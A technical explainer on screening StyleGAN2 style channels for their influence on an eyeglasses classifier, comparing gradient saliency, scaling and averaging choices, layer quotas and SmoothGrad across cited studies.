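# Ranking a generator's channels by their influence on a classifier, with gradients, SmoothGrad and finite differences

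## The generator, the classifier and the purpose of screening

An eyeglasses classifier is a neural network that takes a picture of a face and returns a score for whether the person is wearing glasses. To find out what the score depends on, researchers can connect the classifier to an image generator, a second network that generates synthetic faces. They can change the generator's internal numbers, called channels, one at a time, and each change alters something in the picture, such as the glasses, the eyebrows or the light. The 1024 by 1024 pixel version of StyleGAN2, a generator that Nvidia researchers published in 2019, has 9,088 channels. The task is to find the channels that change the classifier's score.

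Some of the features that influence a classifier are not ones a person would guess. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) edited single channels of generated faces and recorded how an eyeglasses classifier responded. Some edits removed the glasses, and the classifier correctly stopped reporting them. But edits to the eyebrows, the facial expression or the sunlight also lowered its confidence, and in some cases flipped its answer.

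The direct way to find such channels is to try them all by moving each one up and then down, generating a new image and running the classifier each time. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes this exhaustive search. With 9,088 channels, it takes 18,176 generated images for a single face. Screening comes first and takes little computation. It estimates a score for every channel, and only the channels with the highest estimates are then tested by editing the image. Chen and colleagues' testing tool, Detect, keeps at most 15 channels per generator layer, which leaves no more than 390 to test.

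### How StyleGAN2 draws a face

The generator starts with *z*, a list of random numbers. A mapping network turns *z* into *w*, an intermediate list of 512 numbers. In the original StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), this network has eight layers. The synthesis network then produces the picture. Each of its layers multiplies *w* by a learned matrix and adds a constant to get its own set of "styles". The styles from all the layers form the style vector *s*. StyleSpace, or S, is the space of all such vectors, and a channel is one coordinate of *s*.

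What a channel does is fairly simple. A layer receives a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image, and it mixes them using learned weights. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, give the rule:

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$$

Here $w_{ijk}$ is the weight of input map $i$ in output map $j$ (the index $k$ runs over neighbouring positions), and $s_i$ is the style. Doubling $s_i$ doubles the weight of map $i$ everywhere in the image. The layer then rescales the weights so that each output map keeps roughly its usual size, so only the relative sizes of the styles in such a layer matter. Doubling all of them would change essentially nothing, while doubling one shifts the mix towards its map.

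The synthesis network starts from a 4 by 4 grid and doubles the resolution until it reaches the full 1024 by 1024. Each resolution has two layers that produce feature maps (only one at 4 by 4) and one that converts the result to colour. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman count 6,048 channels that act on feature maps and 3,040 that act on the conversion to colour. When they perturbed the colour channels strongly and at random, the colours changed but shapes and facial attributes did not. Among the feature-map channels, they found 1,871 that consistently act on one region of the face image, most often clothes or hair.

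Wu and colleagues left out the colour channels when they looked for controls of specific attributes. That makes sense for editing images, such as adding a hat, but it is riskier when screening a classifier for irrelevant influences. Lighting intensity and exposure, which colour channels could plausibly affect, were among the strongest irrelevant influences that Chen and colleagues found on one classifier.

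Wu and colleagues identified four channels that add or remove eyeglasses, all at the 8 by 8 resolution. They compared the styles of faces with glasses against the average face, then checked the candidate channels by eye. Which of the 9,088 channels a particular classifier responds to is a separate question that depends on the classifier.

### Why researchers edit in StyleSpace

Changing *z* or *w* instead tends to alter several things in the image at once. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes that standard editing systems often change the clothing or background too when they edit a smile, eye colour or hair. If the classifier's score then shifts, nobody can tell which of the changes caused it.

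Wu and colleagues measured how bad the problem is in each space, with a disentanglement score that Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, had proposed. They generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with pretrained classifiers for attributes such as smiling and grey hair, and kept the 31 attributes that were common enough to use. They then trained models to predict each attribute from the coordinates of *z*, *w* or *s*, and looked at which coordinates the predictions relied on. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of coordinate $i$'s importance that goes to attribute $j$, and there are $K$ attributes, the coordinate's score is

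$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

A coordinate scores 1 if it helps predict only one attribute and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. A space's score is the average of its coordinates' scores, with more weight on the more predictive coordinates. A companion measure, completeness, is high when each attribute depends on few coordinates.

Values like 0.75 are hard to interpret by themselves, so the last column below converts each score to the number of attributes, out of 31, that would give the same score if the coordinate's importance were spread evenly over them.

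| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Equivalent number of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 10.7 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 4.9 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 2.4 |

StyleSpace is clearly the best of these, but it is still some way from having one channel per attribute. It probably does better because a style affects a single feature map, whereas a coordinate of *w* feeds into the styles of whole layers.

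I would not lean on the exact figure of 0.75, and the paper itself gives grounds for caution.

On a second set of images, with 25 usable attributes, S scored 0.63, compared with 0.54 for W+, a variant of W that feeds a different *w* to each layer. Eastwood and Williams designed the measure for synthetic data whose true factors are known. Wu and colleagues had to use classifiers' predictions instead, which are sometimes wrong. They found no single channel that cleanly controlled the attribute for 10 of the 26 attributes they examined closely, including "young".

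StyleGAN2 is old for an image generator, but it is still used for this kind of work. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) pairs a version of it with ordinary image classifiers.

### The composed function and its gradient

The synthesis network $G$ turns a style vector $s$ into an image, and $F_t$ is the part of the classifier that turns an image into a score for class $t$. Their composition, $F_t(G(s))$, maps the 9,088 numbers in $s$ to a single score.

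That output is the logit, the classifier's raw score before it is converted to a probability. For a yes-or-no classifier with a single logit $\ell$, the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 about 88%, and a logit of 6 about 99.8%.

The derivative of an ordinary function of one variable is its slope. With 9,088 variables there is one slope for each: hold every channel fixed except channel $c$, and the slope of the logit along that channel is the partial derivative $\partial F_t(G(s))/\partial s_c$. The list of all 9,088 is the gradient. If the partial derivative for some channel is 0.3, raising the channel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. For a small change $\delta$ in general,

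$$F_t(G(s + \delta e_c)) \approx F_t(G(s)) + \delta \cdot \frac{\partial F_t(G(s))}{\partial s_c}$$

where $e_c$ means "channel $c$ only". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this straight-line approximation to rank the pixels of a photograph, and ranking channels applies the same idea to a different set of inputs. A single backward pass through the two networks yields the whole gradient.

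### Why the logit and not the probability

The probability $p$ changes little with the logit $\ell$ when $p is near 0 or 1. The slope of $p$ with respect to $\ell$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.0025 at a logit of 6. An edit that lowers the logit from 6 to 4 removes a third of it but lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 98.2%. Wu and colleagues measure changes in logits because a lipstick classifier gives nearly the same probability for light and strong lipstick, while its logits differ.

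For a yes-or-no classifier and a single image, measuring slopes on the probability instead of the logit doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every channel's slope by the same factor, $p(1-p)$. The choice matters when averaging slopes over many images. With probability slopes, the images on which the classifier is most confident contribute almost nothing to the average, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for them.

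With many classes the choice can change the ranking itself, and here there is a real argument for probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the slope of the probability $y_t$ of class $t$, which in terms of the logits $z_i$ of all the classes is

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial s_c} = y_t \left( \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial s_c} - \sum_i y_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial s_c} \right)$$

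A channel that raises every class's logit by the same amount may have a large logit slope, but the bracket is zero and the channel has no effect on the classifier's answer. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities for this reason, except with methods whose gradients vanish when the classifier is confident, such as a plain gradient. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when they generated images to fit a class, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

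The evidence from tests is mixed. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient methods located the relevant part of an image better when applied to logits, though their performance varied considerably between the two choices. To cancel shifts common to all classes, a user can subtract the highest logit among the other classes from the target's logit and score the difference. The eyeglasses classifier doesn't need this correction, because its single logit is the log-odds of glasses against no glasses, which is already a comparison.

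### Slope, effect and relevance

A sensitivity score, such as a partial derivative, measures only how steeply the logit responds to a channel at this image. It does not measure how much the logit changes under a visible edit, or whether the classifier should respond to the channel at all, though the three are easy to confuse.

The measured effect of a channel is the change in the logit after someone moves the channel by a stated, visible amount and generates the image again. Chen and colleagues use a step of 10 in the units of the style vector, which is far from infinitesimal, and the slope at the starting point may not hold over that distance. Even where it does hold, a steep slope need not mean a large effect. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments whose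 value in ten years is

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to final capital in the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, withdrawing the first reduces final capital by $105,000 and withdrawing the second reduces it by $10,000. The formula is linear, so the order reverses only because the two withdrawals differ in size, not because of curvature. Channels raise the same difficulty, because an equal numerical step may be a large change for one channel and a small one for another.

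Chen and colleagues call a feature relevant to a task if changing it can change the correct answer. When the task is to detect eyeglasses, taking the glasses off a face changes the answer, but raising the eyebrows does not. A channel is spurious if its visible change leaves the correct answer the same but moves the logit by more than a chosen threshold, which was 40% of the original logit in their eyeglasses experiment. A slope or a measured effect cannot show whether a channel is relevant, because both describe what the classifier does. Judging relevance requires looking at the edited picture, and Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about images, to do this.

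Screening can give very different results for classifiers with similar accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers, with accuracies of 99.70% and 99.17% on eyeglasses. Among channels that were influential on more than one face, 86 of the 415 influential edits for the more accurate classifier were spurious, compared with 113 of 168 for the other.

Screening uses the slope as a guide to the measured effect. The slope only has to place most of the influential channels among the few hundred that go on to testing. It doesn't have to predict the size of any effect, and the test corrects the order. The serious mistake is to exclude a channel with a small slope and a large effect, because nobody then edits it to measure that effect.

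### Channel scores and heatmaps

The more familiar use of gradients is the heatmap, which colours each pixel of a picture by how strongly the score responds to it. Channel scores and pixel gradients are closely related. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial F_t(G(s))}{\partial s_c} = \sum_{q} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_q} \cdot \frac{\partial x_q}{\partial s_c}$$

where $x_q$ is the value of pixel $q$. The first factor is the pixel gradient that a heatmap displays. The second is the way channel $c$ changes the picture. A channel therefore scores highly when the change it makes lines up with the changes the classifier responds to, and a channel that repaints a sensitive region can still score near zero if its contributions cancel.

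A heatmap lacks the second factor, so it shows where the classifier responds but not which property of that place matters. *Explaining in Style* makes this point about size and colour, which have no location of their own. A bright patch over a cat's eyes doesn't show whether larger pupils would raise or lower the classifier's score for "cat". Heatmaps are ambiguous in the eyeglasses task too, because the irrelevant features that swayed the more accurate of the two classifiers included frame style and eyebrow height, which are in the same part of the face as the glasses. When Chen and colleagues grouped that task's heatmaps by similarity, the groups kept highlighting the area around the eyeglasses, so it was unclear whether the classifier was using the glasses or something next to them.

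*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gets more information from a heatmap by splitting it into separate maps for the classifier's channels, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. But because these channels belong to the classifier, changing one does not produce a new face to look at. Heatmaps still have a practical advantage because they work on any photograph and need no generator, while a channel score covers only the properties that the generator has learned to vary.

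## Ranking channels with a single gradient

Gradient saliency scores each channel by the partial derivative of the logit with respect to that channel. Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels this way, reasoning that a small change to a pixel with a large derivative affects the score a lot. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (Yan, Zhao and Shen, 2023) applies the idea to StyleSpace to edit faces, and Chen and colleagues use it in Detect to test classifiers. The procedure has six steps.

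1. Draw a random *z*, compute the style vector *s* and generate the image. StyleGAN2 also adds random noise to its feature maps, which alters details such as hair and skin texture. Hold this noise fixed, because Wu and colleagues found that new noise alone shifts classifiers' logits slightly.
2. Run the classifier on the image and read the logit of the target class. Any resizing or cropping between the two networks must be differentiable, or the gradient stops there.
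3. Backpropagate from the logit through the classifier and the generator to *s*. The software has to treat each layer's styles as separate inputs. Differentiating with respect to *w* gives only 512 numbers, each of which mixes the influence of every layer.
4. Multiply each derivative by a scale for its channel, such as the channel's standard deviation over many generated faces. Some users skip this step.
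5. Sort the channels by absolute value and keep the top of the list.
6. Keep the sign of each derivative for the editing stage.

The sign gives the direction in which to move the channel. Detect tries to make the classifier less confident, so for a yes-or-no classifier with logit $\ell$ and slope $\alpha_c$ it moves channel $c$ by

$$\delta_c = -\epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\alpha_c) \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\ell)$$

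where $\epsilon$ is the step size. On a face with glasses and a logit of 6, a channel with a positive slope moves down. On a bare face with a logit of −6, the same channel moves up, since there the classifier loses confidence as the logit rises towards zero. For classifiers with many classes, Detect drops the last factor and simply lowers the target's logit.

### Why one backward pass scores every channel

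The Jacobian $J_G$ of the generator is the table of how each value in the picture responds to each channel. A 1024 by 1024 colour picture has 3,145,728 values, so with 9,088 channels the table has about 28.6 billion entries. The channel scores are the product of this table, transposed, with the pixel gradient:

$$\nabla_s F_t(G(s)) = J_G^{\top}\, \nabla_x F_t$$

Backpropagation computes the product without ever building the table. Write $h_l$ for everything that generator layer $l$ passes on and $s^{(l)}$ for that layer's styles, so that $h_l = \varphi_l(h_{l-1}, s^{(l)})$. Let $g_l$ be the derivative of the logit with respect to $h_l$. The chain rule then gives

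$$g_{l-1} = \left(\frac{\partial \varphi_l}{\partial h_{l-1}}\right)^{\!\top} g_l \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial s^{(l)}} = \left(\frac{\partial \varphi_l}{\partial s^{(l)}}\right)^{\!\top} g_l$$

The backward pass starts at the logit and goes through the classifier to the picture, then through the generator from the finest layer to the coarsest. At each layer, it uses the left-hand formula to get the vector for the next layer and the right-hand formula to get the slopes of all the channels in the current one. Both formulas use $g_l$, which the pass has already computed. After the coarsest layer, every channel has a score. A calculation from the channels to the logit would have to follow each of the 9,088 channels separately.

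For a single style the right-hand formula is quite simple. Since the style multiplies weights, $w'_{ijk} = s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$, its slope is

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial s_i} = \sum_{j,k} w_{ijk}\, \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial w'_{ijk}}$$

The gradients also provide a check on the code. In a layer that rescales its weights, doubling every style has almost no effect, so $\sum_i s_i\, \partial F_t / \partial s_i$ over the layer should be close to zero. The check does not apply to the layers that convert feature maps to colour, because they don't rescale their weights.

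Multiplying by $J_G^{\top}$ also removes the parts of the pixel gradient that correspond to changes no channel can make, because each component of the result is a slope along a direction in which the generator can change its image. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) studies attacks that follow the same kind of gradient, using a generator to reconstruct a classifier's training images. The raw pixel gradients aligned with the generator's directions only slightly better than random vectors did, so the multiplication removes much of what a pixel heatmap displays.

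### An example with three channels

Nobody can check a ranking of 9,088 channels by hand. A formula with three channels can stand in for the generator and classifier:

$$y = 0.8\,s_1 + 4\tanh(s_2) + 0.3\sin(20\,s_3)$$

Take the starting point $s = (0, 3, 0)$, where $y \approx 3.98$. The partial derivatives there are

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_1} = 0.8 \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_2} = 4\left(1 - \tanh^2 3\right) \approx 0.04 \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_3} = 6\cos(0) = 6$$

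Gradient saliency therefore ranks $s_3$ first, $s_1$ second and $s_2$ last. The slope of $s_3$ is 7.5 times that of $s_1$, which is about 20 times that of $s_2$.

### Which output to differentiate

On a single image, the choice between logit and probability affects the ranking only when there are many classes. Rearranging the earlier formula for the slope of the target's probability $y_t$ shows which classes matter most:

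$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial s_c} = y_t \sum_{k \neq t} y_k \left( \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial s_c} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial s_c} \right)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for Grad-CAM, a method that builds heatmaps from the classifier's own feature maps. Each term compares the target with one rival class, and the rivals with the highest probabilities get the most weight. Suppose a dog-breed classifier splits nearly all the probability between two kinds of terrier. Only one term then matters, and ranking channels by the gradient of the target's probability gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the gradient of the gap between the two terriers' logits. The gap is better to use because its gradient doesn't vanish when one class has nearly all the probability.

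Lerma and Lucas point out that a shift common to all the logits doesn't affect the predictions, so two training runs could produce classifiers that make identical predictions but give different rankings by raw logit. They also suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option, though it rarely made a noticeable difference in their preliminary heatmap tests. On a single image, it ranks channels in the same order as the probability, because taking the logarithm divides every slope by the same $y_t$.

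### Units and standard deviations

A raw derivative depends on the units of its channel, and in StyleGAN2 those units are partly an arbitrary result of training. Suppose someone edits the generator so that one style is ten times smaller and the weights it acts on are ten times larger. The product $s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$ is unchanged, so the generator produces exactly the same images. But a step of 0.01 in the new channel has the same effect as a step of 0.1 in the old one, so the slope is ten times larger. The channel may move to the top of the ranking even though neither the generator's output nor the classifier has changed.

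Multiplying by the channel's standard deviation fixes this. If the new channel is $u = s/k$, then

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial u} = k\,\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial s} \qquad \sigma_u = \frac{\sigma_s}{k} \qquad \sigma_u \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial u} = \sigma_s \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial s}$$

The scaled score estimates how much the logit changes when the channel moves by one standard deviation. Scaling can change the order of channels. A channel with slope 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5 ranks above one with slope 0.1 and standard deviation 4 by raw derivative, but below it after scaling, with a score of 0.15 against 0.40. The standard deviations take little compute to estimate, because computing styles requires only the mapping network and the learned matrices, without generating any images. Yan and colleagues used 1,000 samples.

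Leaving the gradient unscaled is defensible when the later test moves every channel by the same step. To a first approximation, an edit's effect is the slope times the step, so the raw slope then gives the right order. Detect ranks by the raw derivative and moves every channel by 10. Chen and colleagues justify the common step by noting that style values lie in stable numeric ranges. If the test instead moves each channel by, say, two standard deviations, the slope should be scaled by the standard deviation. Yan and colleagues rank by raw gradients but edit single channels in units of the standard deviation, up to three in either direction. A channel with a modest slope and a wide range could therefore be one of their best controls and still rank low on their list.

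### Signs and averages

On a single image, absolute values are the clear choice over signed ones. A channel that lowers the logit as it rises matters as much as one that raises it, and sorting by signed values would put the channels that lower the logit most at the bottom. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* supports this for pixels, where it found that gradient methods consistently depended on taking absolute values.

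With many images, it matters whether we take the absolute value before or after averaging. Engineers have long dealt with this question in global sensitivity analysis of complicated simulations, and *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) describes the main options: the mean slope $\mu$, the mean absolute slope $\mu^*$ and the mean squared slope $\nu$. The table applies them to three invented channels on four faces, using $\sqrt{\nu}$ so that the units agree.

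| Channel | Slopes on four faces | $\mu$ | $\mu^*$ | $\sqrt{\nu}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Each column ranks the channels differently. The plain mean puts channel A last, although the classifier responds to it on every face. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024) credits Campolongo and colleagues with switching to absolute values so that opposite signs don't cancel. Squaring favours channels like C, which matter a lot on a few faces.

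*Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) surveys bounds that connect the squared version to the share of the output's variance due to an input, including its interactions with other inputs. For independent, normally distributed inputs, this share is at most $\sigma_c^2 \nu_c / V$, where $V$ is the variance of the output, so the standard deviation appears here too. StyleSpace channels are far from independent, since the 512 numbers in an ordinary *w* determine all 9,088 of them, so the bound motivates the squared version here but isn't guaranteed to hold.

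The right average depends on the purpose. Yan and colleagues average the signed gradients, which suits their aim of finding a control that adds or removes glasses in the same way on any face. A channel that raises the logit on one face and lowers it on another is no use to them. Someone looking for anything that sways a classifier should prefer $\mu^*$ or $\nu$, because a channel with inconsistent effects may well be spurious. Recording $\mu$ as well takes no extra gradient computations, and $|\mu|/\mu^*$ is 1 when the slope has the same sign on every face and near 0 when positive and negative slopes cancel.

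### Which images to use

A gradient describes one image. That is enough to explain the classifier's answer for a particular face, and Detect starts afresh with every face, but a single face is a poor sample for describing the classifier in general. Yan and colleagues found that when they ranked channels on one style vector, edits to the top-ranked channels had no clear relation to the attribute. At an earlier stage of their work, they ranked channels by how strongly each changed a region of the face. From a picture of someone with black hair, they found a channel for black hair but not the one for red hair.

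Their remedy is to average over positive examples, meaning faces that the classifier labels as having the attribute. They generated 1,000 faces, and between 20 and 50 positives were enough to find the channels for an attribute. They left out negative examples, arguing that a picture without the attribute can't show which channels control it. That seems right for channels that modify something already there. A channel that thickens spectacle frames has nothing to thicken on a face without glasses, so its slope will be near zero. The argument is less obviously right for a channel that makes glasses appear, because its most interesting effect is on faces without them, though a small step may not produce any glasses and the slope could miss the effect. Someone who wants to know what makes a classifier report glasses that aren't there needs the negatives, whatever their slopes.

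*Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search* (Han, Yang and Fu, 2021) scales each image's gradient to unit length before taking the mean, which keeps a few images from dominating it. The paper differentiates probabilities, so the scaling also cancels the factor $p(1-p)$, which would otherwise make the gradients very small for images on which the classifier is confident. However, an image on which the classifier hardly responds to anything then counts as much as one on which it responds strongly.

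Han and colleagues also compared general directions with image-specific ones, but for editing in *w* rather than ranking channels. Their edits had to change one attribute, such as age, while preserving another, such as glasses. They scored each method by the area under a curve of preservation against success, where 1 is perfect. A general direction for each attribute, taken from a linear classifier, scored 0.866, and they report that averaged gradients gave edits of similar quality. Gradients from the image alone scored 0.839. The best result, 0.903, came from using a mostly general direction for the attribute to change, since this better captured what the attribute generally looks like, and a purely image-specific direction for the attribute to preserve, since avoiding side effects on a given face required that face's own gradient.

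Averaging over different faces is not the same as SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of one face and still describes only that face.

### One list or a quota per layer

In a single global list, a layer with large slopes can crowd out the rest. When Wu and colleagues perturbed the colour channels by equal numbers of standard deviations, the fine layers changed the picture far more than the coarse and middle ones, so scaling by the standard deviation doesn't equalize the layers' effects.

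A quota guarantees every layer a place on the list, however the influence is distributed. If 40 channels in one layer matter and the quota is 15, screening drops 25 of them, yet it still keeps 15 channels from a layer with no influence. The coarse layers also have 512 channels each while the two finest have 32, so a quota of 15 would admit 3% of a coarse layer and nearly half of a fine one. Chen and colleagues chose 15 for the coarse and middle layers and 5 for the finest, after finding that most of the channels with a large measured effect were in the early layers.

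Yan and colleagues pick the layers that respond most strongly to an attribute and take the top channels within them. They discard every layer above the 15th because these layers affect the colour of the whole image. For screening, discarding them carries the same risk as leaving out the colour channels.

The cut-off matters because the slopes decrease gradually down the ranking. When Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each of 9,088 channels changes the mouth region, the top 200 were on average about 30 times as strong as the rest, but accounted for only 40.6% of the total gradient strength. A reasonable compromise is to take the top channels from the global list and add a few from any layer not represented among them.

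### Gradient maps

Before anyone ranked StyleSpace channels by a classifier's gradient, Wu and colleagues used gradients to find where in the picture each channel acts. They computed a gradient map for each channel, which records how strongly each place in the picture responds to it. Computing this map requires no classifier score, because it uses the chain-rule factor $\partial x_q / \partial s_c$ and omits $\partial F_t / \partial x_q$.

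They then compared each map with the regions of the face, such as hair or mouth, which a segmentation network had outlined. For a region $M$, they kept the strongest part of the map, choosing the threshold so that this part $A$ had the same area as the region, and computed

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|M|^2}$$

If the denominator were $|M|$, the score would be the fraction of the region that the channel affects. Squaring $|M|$ favours small regions. On a coarse grid, covering half of a 20-cell mouth scores 0.025, while covering 90% of a 200-cell head of hair scores 0.0045. They repeated this for 1,000 faces and called a channel locally active if the same region scored highest for most faces, and at least twice as often as the next most frequent region.

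Gradient maps take much more computation than gradient saliency, because they need a backward pass from each place in the picture instead of from a single logit. Wu and colleagues reduced the maps to 32 by 32 cells to make this feasible, which still leaves 1,024 starting points for each face.

Maps of where each channel acts are useful alongside a ranking, though they don't show whether a change affects the classifier's output. When Wu and colleagues looked for the channels behind an attribute using only 20 example faces, restricting the search to channels active in the right region brought a correct one into the top five more than 92% of the time. The maps also led them to channels for arched and bushy eyebrows that their search by attribute had missed. Someone screening an eyeglasses classifier could use the maps to flag high-scoring channels that act on the clothes or the background, where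 any influence is suspicious.

### How gradient rankings compare with example-based ones

That search by attribute uses no gradients at all. For faces with the attribute, Wu and colleagues measured how far each channel lies from its average over all faces, in standard deviations. They then divided the size of the mean deviation by its spread:

$$\theta_c = \frac{|\mu_c|}{\sigma_c}$$

A channel scores highly if people with glasses consistently have an unusual value there. This correlation can be misleading. Older people wear glasses more often in the photographs that trained the generator, so a channel that adds wrinkles might score highly for glasses. A gradient instead measures how the classifier's output changes when the channel changes and the others stay fixed.

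Yan and colleagues compared the two methods by editing single channels. They divided the change in the target attribute's logit by the average change in the other attributes' logits, with both changes measured in standard deviations. For eyeglasses, the ratio was 7.31 for the channel from their method and 0.53 for the channel from the older method. Editing the older method's channel therefore changed the other attributes more, on average, than the eyeglasses.

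| Attribute | Wu and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.53 | 7.31 |
| Smiling | 2.46 | 8.42 |
| Gender | 1.89 | 4.54 |
| Goatee | 5.49 | 6.20 |
| Black hair | 8.03 | 8.03 |

The channel lists in the two papers make it hard to accept this result as a clear win for gradients. For smiling, gender and goatee, both methods rank the same channel first. If the test used the top-ranked channels, the ranking can't explain the difference in scores, and the edits must have differed in some other way, perhaps in size or direction. Dividing the target effect by the side effects removes the influence of edit size only if the two grow in proportion.

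Yan and colleagues write that the older method fails to find channels for eyeglasses, but the appendix by Wu and colleagues lists four. Two of these are also among the three that Yan and colleagues list. The top-ranked channel is number 288 in one paper and number 228 of the same layer in the other, which could easily be the same channel with a typing error. The eyeglasses ratio of 0.53 probably reflects the particular edit more than the method that found the channel.

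The evaluation is also somewhat circular. Yan and colleagues describe only one set of attribute classifiers, so they apparently used the same networks to pick the channels and to judge the edits. Han and colleagues avoided this by measuring with a second set of classifiers with a different architecture. The circularity is harmless in screening, where the aim is to find what changes this particular classifier's output.

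The agreement between the lists is more informative than the ratios. One method uses the statistics of faces with glasses and the other uses a classifier's gradients, yet both rank largely the same channels highly.

### Gradients of a classifier trained on latent codes

In *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022; not the group that developed Detect) train a small network to predict an attribute directly from the generator's latent code, using only 30 examples for each value of the attribute. They differentiate this network, so the backward pass includes neither the generator nor the image classifier. The saliency of a coordinate is again the absolute value of its partial derivative, but the coordinates are those of the latent code rather than StyleSpace.

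They use the ranking mainly to choose which coordinates to leave unchanged. Making a face older tends to add glasses, because the two often appear together in the training photographs. So they compute the gradients for age and glasses, find the coordinates where the glasses gradient is largest in absolute value, and set these to zero in the age direction. They exclude between 50 and 250 coordinates for each unwanted attribute, and 100 worked acceptably throughout. They then take a short step and recompute the gradients at the new point, because the gradients change as the face changes.

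To test the method, they took 3,000 generated faces close to a classifier's decision boundary and edited each one until the chosen attribute flipped. An edit counted as a success only if the other three attributes kept their labels. The gradient method succeeded on 66% of the eyeglasses edits and 61% of the age edits, compared with 35% and 0.3% for Wu and colleagues' single channels. Wu and colleagues had themselves found that no single channel cleanly controls "young", so much of the gap probably comes from comparing edits to one channel with edits to many. The 35% success rate on eyeglasses is a second reason to doubt that their method simply fails on glasses.

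This shortcut has a serious drawback for screening. It uses the gradients of the small network, which learned from a few dozen labels, rather than those of the classifier under test. If the classifier also responds to eyebrows or sunlight, the small network may not.

### Later uses

In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024) used the ranking to look for conditions under which a classifier fails. They trained a StyleGAN2 on handwritten digits, half of which they had blurred and covered with noise. They then averaged the gradient of the true class's score over many generated digits, either across all classes or within each class, and ranked the style channels by the result.

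The ten highest-ranked channels controlled recognisable kinds of damage. Three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. Le Coz and colleagues checked the ranking by comparing digits that the classifier got right with digits that it got wrong. The values of the top three channels had visibly different distributions in the two groups, while those of three randomly chosen channels did not. This check doesn't rely on the gradient, so it is better evidence than another set of edits chosen by gradient, although it covers only three channels on very simple images.

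They then moved one channel at a time, starting from the average digit of each class, until the classifier's probability for the true class fell to 50%. The 4s became noisy or their shape broke, whereas the 3s tended to turn into an 8, a 5 or a 1. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also searches a generator's latent space for changes that alter a prediction, but it does so to produce altered images rather than to rank channels.

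Le Coz and colleagues had to skip some of the highest-ranked ones when choosing channels for these edits, because moving them had no effect on the classification.

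## SmoothGrad as an average over noisy copies

A channel can have a steep slope but no effect when changed, if the slope holds only over a tiny distance. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that pixel gradients can vary over such tiny distances. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with faint random noise added. A person could not tell the two apart, and the classifier labelled every image in between correctly. Yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated along the way by a substantial fraction of the largest derivative anywhere in the image.

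Many classifiers use the ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at creases. The slope is constant within a piece and jumps at each crease, and ordinary training does nothing to make the slopes of neighbouring pieces agree.

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to the image $x$ many times and average the gradients:

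$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla F_t(x + \varepsilon_n), \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies $N$. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values generally worked well, although the best level varied from image to image. Beyond 50 copies, the heatmaps hardly changed.

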